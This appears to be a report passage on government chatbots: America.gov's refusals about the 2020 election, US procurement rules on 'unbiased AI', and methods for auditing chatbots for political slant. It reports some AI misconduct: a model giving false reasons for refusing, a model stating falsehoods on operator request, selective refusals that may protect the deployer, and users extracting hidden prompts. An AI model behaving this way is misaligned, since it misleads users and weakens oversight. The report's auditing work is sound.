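The latest published test of the site's political answers appears to be from 6 October. Don Moynihan, a scholar of public administration and a critic of the Trump administration, asked the site some questions for *America.gov* (Moynihan, 2026) and found it "basically reliable", although it would not comment on some political matters. He did not list his questions or say how often the site refused to answer.

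Moynihan expects the answers to get worse as the administration rewrites the federal pages behind them. He cites Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, who asked whether vaccines cause autism and did not get a useful answer. Moynihan blames the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's altered vaccine page. One answer is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the chatbot relied on that page. Even a complete history of the system prompt would not record changes to the federal pages.

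America.gov was still in use in mid-November. *How Airbnb cofounder and US Design Chief Joe Gebbia* (Sataua, 2026) describes plans for the site but does not discuss its political answers. No newer test appears to have come out by early December, so it is not publicly known whether the site now answers questions about the 2020 election consistently.

### Federal rules on unbiased AI

President Trump had already signed an executive order in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

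The truth-seeking principle appears to support the chatbot's first answers, because the winner of the 2020 election is a question of fact and the official record is clear. But a refusal contains no false statement. The order is also mainly about what companies sell to agencies, and it is much less clear that the order restricts instructions officials add to a model after buying it.

In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House Office of Management and Budget explained how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must write the principles into contracts for language models and obtain basic documentation from suppliers, including an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask for more detail, such as how a supplier tests for bias and what system-level instructions it has added. The memorandum places no general duty on agencies to publish this information.

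GSA then introduced a standard clause, mandatory in its new AI contracts from 19 October 2026. The clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually and prioritise accuracy, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem with the model.

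GSA issued the clause in a memo it updated the day before America.gov's launch, and contracting officers could use it immediately. They can also add it to existing agreements, but nothing public indicates that they have done so for this site.

The clause's notice requirement would be very important for changes like those on America.gov. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. If Google altered Gemini in a way that made it favour one party, GSA should learn of it within a week, but the public might not. If a White House official had asked for the alteration, Google would be notifying the government of a change the government itself had requested.

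Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had raised major concerns about earlier drafts of GSA's AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA removed most mentions of the principles and dropped a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, welcomed the change with a "Hallelujah" (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026). She considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

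Civil liberties groups still see a risk of political pressure. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks the final version gives officials less room to do this than the drafts did, but that one could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

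If a supplier knew that an agency had complained about a model's answers on the 2020 election, refusing to answer might look safer than giving an answer that an official could call ideological, especially if the official could suspend the model at any time. The contract would not require false answers, but a rule meant to prevent bias could encourage the refusals that Dale and AFP recorded.

### What developers let operators do

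Developers also publish rules for operators, the organisations that build products on their models. The most detailed are probably in the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which is relevant to GOV.UK Chat because Claude writes its answers. It allows an operator to limit Claude to certain subjects and to keep its instructions confidential. Claude should generally follow such restrictions if a legitimate organisation might plausibly have a reason for them.

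But under the constitution, operators may not turn Claude against its users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive users in ways that harm their interests, or deny that it has a system prompt. Anthropic counts selective emphasis and technically true but misleading statements as deception.

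On GOV.UK Chat, this would let officials tell Claude not to discuss the causes of driving-test delays. Claude should then tell the learner driver that it cannot help with that question. If officials told Claude to say the wait was six weeks when it was twenty, it should refuse. An instruction to mention new examiners but leave out the missed target is less clear-cut. It would seem to break the rule on selective emphasis if it gave the learner a false impression, but officials could describe it as a limit on the topics Claude may discuss.

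OpenAI's *Model Spec* also lets operators restrict the subjects a model discusses. It tells the model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and its 2025 version listed omitted viewpoints and refusals to discuss controversial topics as forms of steering. By that reasoning, a refusal can influence people as well as a statement can, but the passage is about the model's own agenda and does not forbid operators from offering a narrow service.

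The two companies that supply America.gov have published less about the relationship between operators and users. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes made in order to deceive. This seems to rule out a chatbot that told people Trump had won in 2020, but not one that declined to discuss the election. The 2025 policy for Grok was more general and mainly required customers to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the company's guardrails.

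These policies are weak protection against a government. A developer can train its model to resist certain instructions, but training is unreliable. In the Oversight Board's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes gave a false reason for refusing. A developer can also threaten to withdraw its model from an operator that breaks the rules, but few companies would want to do that to a government that regulates them. A government may also negotiate its own terms, and neither Google nor Musk's company appears to have published its terms for supplying America.gov.

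The refusals on 29 and 30 September would probably have been allowed even if the developers enforced every rule. The chatbot told people that it would not answer, so they could look up the election result elsewhere.

### Publishing prompts and changes

If officials had published the system prompt and a record of every change, reporters could have checked within minutes whether a new instruction caused the refusals. When Axios asked the chatbot, it replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions". A model's description of its own instructions would not have been reliable evidence anyway.

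Grok's history as a commercial chatbot shows how useful a visible prompt can be. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing Grok's system prompts online. xAI is also one of America.gov's suppliers, but the government keeps the site's equivalent instructions private.

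The executive order on woke AI also treats disclosure as practical, since it lets suppliers show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt, among other documents. It tells agencies to avoid demanding more sensitive technical data where they can. If a supplier can show its prompt to the government without unacceptable risk, the government could probably publish much of its own prompt.

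The main objection to publishing prompts is that they help attackers. British officials keep GOV.UK Chat's prompts private partly because they found in tests that reading the prompts made misuse easier. A published list of blocked phrases would also show people how to avoid them. And a prompt may contain details of other government systems the chatbot connects to.

However, keeping a prompt secret offers limited protection, because determined users can often get a model to reveal it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, advised developers in its 2025 list of risks for language models not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. Passwords and access controls belong in other parts of the system. A prompt that contains nothing dangerous would be much safer to publish.

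Publishing a change log would reveal less than publishing the prompts, but it would still answer the main question about America.gov. Each entry could give the time and a plain description of the change, such as "29 September, 11:40: chatbot now declines questions about election results", along with the part of the system that changed and the reason. A complete log would cover the models, guardrails and searchable documents as well as the prompt.

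Officials could leave an embarrassing change out of such a log, but this would be riskier if the site published a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt's text, each time the prompt changed. Even a one-word edit produces a different hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to a long prompt. The public would therefore learn when the prompt changed without seeing its text. An auditor who later received the full text could recalculate the hash to confirm that officials had handed over the same text they had hashed. The hash would not prove that the site was using that prompt, so the auditor would also need access to the running system.

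Freedom-of-information requests are slower. US agencies normally have 20 working days to respond and often take much longer, so a request would not have explained the refusals in launch week. GSA has to answer these requests, though it could try to withhold material as a supplier's confidential business information. The National Design Studio may be exempt because the law does not cover the president's immediate staff. The public usually cannot request White House records until five years after a president leaves office.

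A request also fails if nobody kept the record. In August 2026 the National Archives advised that an agency's use of AI does not automatically create federal records and that no single rule fits every case, according to *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies need not apply the retention rules to AI that staff use for "personal convenience". It would be hard to argue that a national website's live instructions are for personal convenience, but early drafts and discarded versions might be easier to lose.

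Another proposal is the SMART Act, a bill supported by the free speech group FIRE. It would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. As an example of pressure on AI companies, FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* cites a letter from Missouri's attorney general threatening to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The bill might reveal a White House request that Google change Gemini's answers. It would be less useful if White House staff edited America.gov's prompt themselves, since they would not need to contact a company.

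The government has its own reason to disclose more. Moynihan warns that if people come to see America.gov as partisan, half the country will be less willing to use it and a later government will abandon it. No law like the Voice of America firewall separates the chatbot from the White House, so users have little besides its answers to help them decide whether to trust it.

The security argument for keeping the chatbot's instructions private will become stronger in 2027, when America.gov is due to start handling forms, applications and renewals, including Medicare enrolment. An attacker who manipulates the chatbot might then reach personal data or change an application, as well as make it say something false or offensive. The National Design Studio could reduce the conflict between security and transparency by separating the two functions, publishing the instructions for answering general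 questions and keeping those for handling applications private.

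## How to test a government chatbot for slant

Outsiders usually have to judge a government chatbot by its answers alone. Slant is a measurable difference in how a chatbot treats comparable questions about different political sides, so one answer reveals little about it, and testers need many questions and a fair comparison. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have developed several methods for testing commercial models, mostly to find out whether a model leans left or right. Testers need to adapt these methods to find out whether a government chatbot favours the government that runs it.

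### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give the model a political quiz written for people. Researchers have often used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents agree or disagree with each one, strongly or not, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

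*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed how unreliable the Political Compass Test is for measuring a language model's slant. Of 12 earlier studies that gave models the test, 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. Without such a prompt, all ten models in the 2024 study often failed to pick an option, and four never picked one. Most of the answers that didn't pick an option gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore changed the models' usual behaviour.

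Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. The researchers also asked two models to write freely, for example in a blog post. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed with the statement in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with it in free text.

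Newer models have replaced all of these, but some tests still force models to choose. The design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A government chatbot should decline to pick a candidate, so forcing it to choose one would reveal little about the answers citizens get.

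A ministry could still use a questionnaire to compare models before buying one. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for large-scale comparisons of models, and limits its conclusions to positions on that test. To test a finished chatbot, the ministry would do better to follow Röttger and colleagues, who recommend testing the tasks that users actually bring, varying the wording, and claiming nothing beyond the setting tested.

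A Swedish team came closer to this before the country's 2026 election. It gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared them with the parties' stated positions. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The middle is a poor target for a government chatbot, though, because a chatbot that always takes the middle position will usually agree with the government when a centrist coalition is in office.

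### Matched requests from opposing sides

In a paired-prompt test, the tester makes the same request about two opposing sides and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republican alternative. A language model scores each pair on whether the two answers are similarly helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

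In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Both comparisons are for the models without a system prompt.

A score of 98.3% still leaves about 23 uneven pairs out of 1,350, and the percentage does not show which side got the worse answer in each. The method also assumes that both sides deserve equally good treatment. That is fair when the task is to argue a case, but it may not be fair for factual questions, because one government's record may be worse than another's.

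A model can also be even-handed between parties without being independent of its operator. The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to state falsehoods when a system prompt asked for them and the harm seemed low. A ministry that chose a model by its even-handedness score could therefore get one that treats left and right alike but repeats the ministry's own false claims.

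### Open questions scored on several scales

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings for each topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scores the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five failings:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
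- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a valid reason

In October 2025, OpenAI reported worst-case political bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, both older models. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions distorted the answers most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

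The five wordings in OpenAI's test are worth copying. An audit could ask about the same late benefit payment as a loyal, a neutral and an angry citizen would, which would help to separate sycophancy from deference to the deployer, as in the two-by-two experiment described earlier. But OpenAI's test doesn't score accuracy, and it leaves out answers that depend on web search. That omission matters for a government chatbot, where the choice of documents may be the main source of slant. OpenAI also apparently wrote the questions itself, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*.

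### Ratings by citizens

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let members of the public decide what counts as slanted. They showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgements. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Respondents rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

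The *Washington Post* used questions from this research to test newer models in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

Grok favoured Republicans in forced choices, leaned left in the *Post*'s test and scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's. The tests used different versions of Grok, but they also set different tasks, and no single figure can measure a model's overall slant.

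Having citizens rate a government chatbot's answers would give an audit some legitimacy, because supporters of every party would have a say. But few raters would notice if an answer about driving tests left out an auditor's report on them, and the governing party's supporters might see an accurate account of a government failure as an attack. Ratings are best used to judge framing, after someone else has checked the facts.

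### An election audit worth copying

An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, would be easier to adapt. In June 2026, ISD asked models from six developers about voting in ten US states. For each state, it asked 15 ordinary questions, such as whether residents can vote by mail, and five leading questions based on disputed claims (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). ISD asked every question in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 responses.

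Before scoring responses to the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each question, including deadlines and exceptions. They classified each model response as accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, wrong, or declined. A language model looked for possible errors, and seven analysts made the final decisions. The analysts later reviewed 300 responses a second time to check that they were applying the categories consistently.

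In English, 71% of responses to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete responses fell to 55%, mostly because the models left out more. If ISD had counted only false statements, it would have missed incomplete responses, the most common problem, and much of the difference between languages.

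Responses about Utah's mail ballots were more likely to explain a rule when the question asked about it directly. The ballots have a field for four digits of identification, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that officials could check the signature instead. A government chatbot might likewise confirm an embarrassing fact, such as a missed target, when asked about it directly but leave it out when someone asks how to book a test. An audit should therefore ask about each failure directly and also ask broader questions where it is relevant.

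The audit has limits. ISD asked each question only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between models. It reached five of the six models through developer interfaces and entered the questions for Meta's chatbot by hand. It chose states partly because their rules had changed or caused disputes, which probably made the questions harder than average.

### Amsterdam's own criteria

A public body can also set its own standards. The City of Amsterdam helped develop a test of more than 30 models in Dutch, which Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Values to Benchmarks*. Nine of the city's experts advised on what to measure, and 429 users of its internal chatbot answered a survey. The test's six criteria are factual accuracy, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data.

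The experts wanted to score honesty separately because they could accept a model that failed to answer if it admitted its limits. The researchers tested honesty with 530 prompts that a model cannot properly answer, for instance because the premise is false or essential information is missing. GPT-5 scored highest for factual accuracy (0.76) but lowest for honesty (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Samson and colleagues suggest that training for perceived helpfulness may reward confident answers.

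The city's experts gave political bias a lower priority, and the benchmark does not test it. None of the ten values they rated in the initial questionnaire concerned favouring the city. This is understandable because many of the intended uses are internal, such as simplifying letters and summarising documents. But a chatbot for the public would need a criterion for whether it favours the city.

The honesty test should also include questions that the chatbot's documents do answer, to check whether it wrongly claims to have no information about an embarrassing subject. Without them, a chatbot that declined every question would do very well, because the other prompts have no proper answer.

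### A test set about the deploying government

Testers could use ISD's approach and write the reference answers first. Each question needs an answer in a public document, such as an audit, a statistical release, a court judgment or a prosecutor's announcement. For party positions, testers could use manifestos and voting records. Samson and colleagues cite a Dutch benchmark that draws on 2,701 parliamentary motions and the votes of 15 parties.

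The same kinds of question can then cover the present government and three comparisons. These examples are invented:

| | Service failure | Corruption | Political position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present government | Have waits for driving tests risen since the election? | Has anyone faced charges over the health ministry's contracts? | Why does the government support the new housing rules? |
| Previous government | Did waits for driving tests rise before the election? | Did anyone face charges over the last government's rail contracts? | Why did the last government oppose these rules? |
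| Opposition | Have waits for building permits risen in the city it runs? | Has anyone faced charges over its mayor's contracts? | Why does the opposition want to scrap the rules? |
| Foreign government | Have waits for driving tests risen next door? | Has anyone there faced charges over hospital contracts? | Why does that government support similar rules? |

The previous government is usually the best comparison because it ran the same agencies. But departments withdraw old pages, so the chatbot may have less information about that government. The opposition is current, but it may have no recent record of running national services. A foreign government has no stake in the chatbot, but a chatbot limited to domestic services can reasonably refuse every question about it.

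An election that changes the government is a particularly good time to test. If testers ask the same questions before and after it, they can see whether the chatbot favours one party or whichever party is in power. The Cardiff study of the BBC could not fully separate these two kinds of slant.

The choice of questions can be slanted, so researchers sympathetic to different parties should agree on the list before anyone sees an answer. They could take the wording from complaints, call-centre records and parliamentary questions to make the test resemble real use. Half the questions should have answers that reflect well on the government, so that testers can tell whether the chatbot selectively refuses unflattering questions or is cautious in general.

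### Four separate scores

Suppose the reference answer to the learner driver's question contains four facts: the average wait is 20 weeks, the agency has missed its target for two years, the auditor blamed poor planning, and the agency is hiring examiners. The chatbot replies, "The average wait is 20 weeks. The agency is hiring more examiners."

| Score | What testers measure | Result for this reply |
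|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of the chatbot's statements that match the documents | 2 of 2 |
| Omission | Share of the required facts that are missing | 2 of 4 |
| Refusal | Whether the chatbot declined all or part of the question | Answered |
| Framing | Whether the order and wording favour one side, from −2 (harsh) to +2 (kind) | +1 |

A chatbot's reply can be accurate but omit facts that embarrass the agency, and a single average score would hide that omission. When the chatbot refuses to answer, testers should record whether it provided a useful link.

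For the framing score, testers could replace the names in each answer with "Government A" and ask supporters of several parties whether the answer favours that government. Without the names, these readers would have to judge the wording, though details in some answers would still reveal the country or party.

Testers should report each score as well as the gap between governments. If a chatbot searches only guidance, it might omit the auditor's findings about every government. The gap would then be zero, but citizens would still not learn about current failures.

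### How large a gap has to be

Chance alone will produce some difference between two sets of questions. In an invented test, a chatbot refuses 60 of 200 questions about the deploying government (30%) and 36 of 200 comparable questions about its predecessor (18%). The gap is 12 percentage points. This formula gives a 95% confidence interval for it:

> (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

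Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. With the figures from the test, it becomes:

> 0.12 ± 1.96 × √[(0.30 × 0.70)/200 + (0.18 × 0.82)/200] = 0.12 ± 0.083

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. This one excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the measured gap, but the true gap could be fairly small or very large.

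The formula treats the two sets of questions as independent. If each question about the present government has a partner about the previous one, testers can get a more precise result by comparing the pairs. Suppose the chatbot refused both questions in 26 pairs, only the question about the present government in 34, and only its partner in 10. The gap is still 12 points, because (34 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.12, but the margin of error is now:

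> 1.96 × √[34 + 10 − (34 − 10)²/200] ÷ 200 = 0.063

The interval narrows to between about 6 and 18 points. Good matching therefore gives more precision without any extra questions.

Detecting a smaller gap takes a much larger test. If the refusal rates were 20% and 15%, 200 questions on each side would give a margin of error of about 7 points, which is more than the gap. With 800 on each side, the margin would fall to just under 4 points. Asking 40 questions five times each does not replace asking 200 different questions, because the repeats show only how consistently the chatbot treats those 40. The Oversight Board's study of political criticism had this weakness.

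Testers also need to choose their main comparison in advance. Four scores and three comparison governments produce 12 comparisons. If these were independent, a chatbot with no slant would still have a 46% chance of showing at least one significant difference at the usual 5% level.

A gap too large for chance still needs an explanation. If the chatbot also refuses flattering questions about the present government 12 points more often, it is probably avoiding current politics in general. If it refuses flattering questions about both governments at the same 10% rate, the extra refusals are specific to answers that embarrass the present government. That would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot protects its deployer, though not that anyone intended it to.

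### What can distort the result

Matched questions about two governments can have different correct answers. If hospital waits rose by two weeks under the last government and by seven under this one, an accurate chatbot will describe this one's record as worse. Testers should compare each answer with a reference answer to the same question before comparing how the chatbot treats the two governments. They should also match corruption cases by legal stage, such as investigation, charge or conviction.

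A model used to grade a chatbot's answers may itself be slanted. In Anthropic's test, Claude graded answers from Claude and its competitors. Its judgements of even-handedness agreed with GPT-5's 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they share a bias.

The two graders also disagreed about evasive answers, which are especially important in a government chatbot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. With GPT-5 as the judge, a chatbot could politely avoid discussing the auditor's findings and still score well.

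One way to check the judge model is to have it score the same answer twice, the second time with the party names swapped. If the framing score changes, the names are affecting it. People from different parties should also score a random sample of answers without seeing the model's scores.

A chatbot that reuses stored answers, as America.gov may, can look more consistent than it is. Testers can repeat questions over several days and vary the wording.

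A silent update could be mistaken for slant if, for example, a tester asks all the questions about the present government on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, and the chatbot is updated in between. Asking both questions in a pair within minutes of each other, in random order, would mostly prevent this. Testers can also ask a few fixed questions every day to find out when the chatbot changes. The website Tracking AI, run by Maxim Lott, already does this with commercial chatbots.

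Access may be the hardest problem. GOV.UK Chat is available only in an app that requires users to sign in. At the chatbot's average speed in trials, a program could ask it 400 questions in just over 70 minutes, but a person who spent two minutes on each would need more than 13 hours. Testing the underlying model through its API would be faster, but it would leave out the government's documents, system prompt and guardrails, which are the parts that most need testing.

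### Who should run the audit

The operator can run the most informative audit. For example, the Government Digital Service can see GOV.UK Chat's prompts and whether the router or the final check stopped an answer. But its staff work for the government whose failures the questions would cover, and they would choose which results to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar conflict of interest when they test their own models, although Anthropic reported slightly higher scores for two competitors and released its questions for others to use.

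A regulator could demand the same records without running the chatbot. But a regulator under ministers' control might treat unwelcome facts as bias. Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration demanded AI free of ideological bias without explaining how to measure bias or how to keep the effort from becoming censorship. GSA's new contract clause raises this problem because the government that deploys a model can also test it for bias.

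State auditors are better placed to run these tests in countries where they answer to parliament. Canada's auditor general has already tested the tax agency's chatbot, though not for slant. An auditor could require officials to hand over prompts, logs and old versions. But it would have an interest in the result, because some questions would test whether the chatbot repeats the auditor's criticisms, so outside researchers should write at least some of the reference answers.

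Journalists and academics have the most freedom to publish embarrassing results, and they don't need permission to ask questions. But they cannot see why an answer has changed, as with America.gov, and they may lose access if the operator limits the number of questions or blocks automated testing.

The best arrangement would probably be a yearly audit by an independent state auditor, with outsiders free to repeat it. The operator would supply the records and a way to ask questions in bulk. The auditor would also ask some of the same questions through ordinary accounts to check that the public gets the same answers. The auditor could publish half of the questions, with every answer and score, so that others could check the judgements. It would keep the other half secret and replace them each year so that officials couldn't tune the chatbot to pass.
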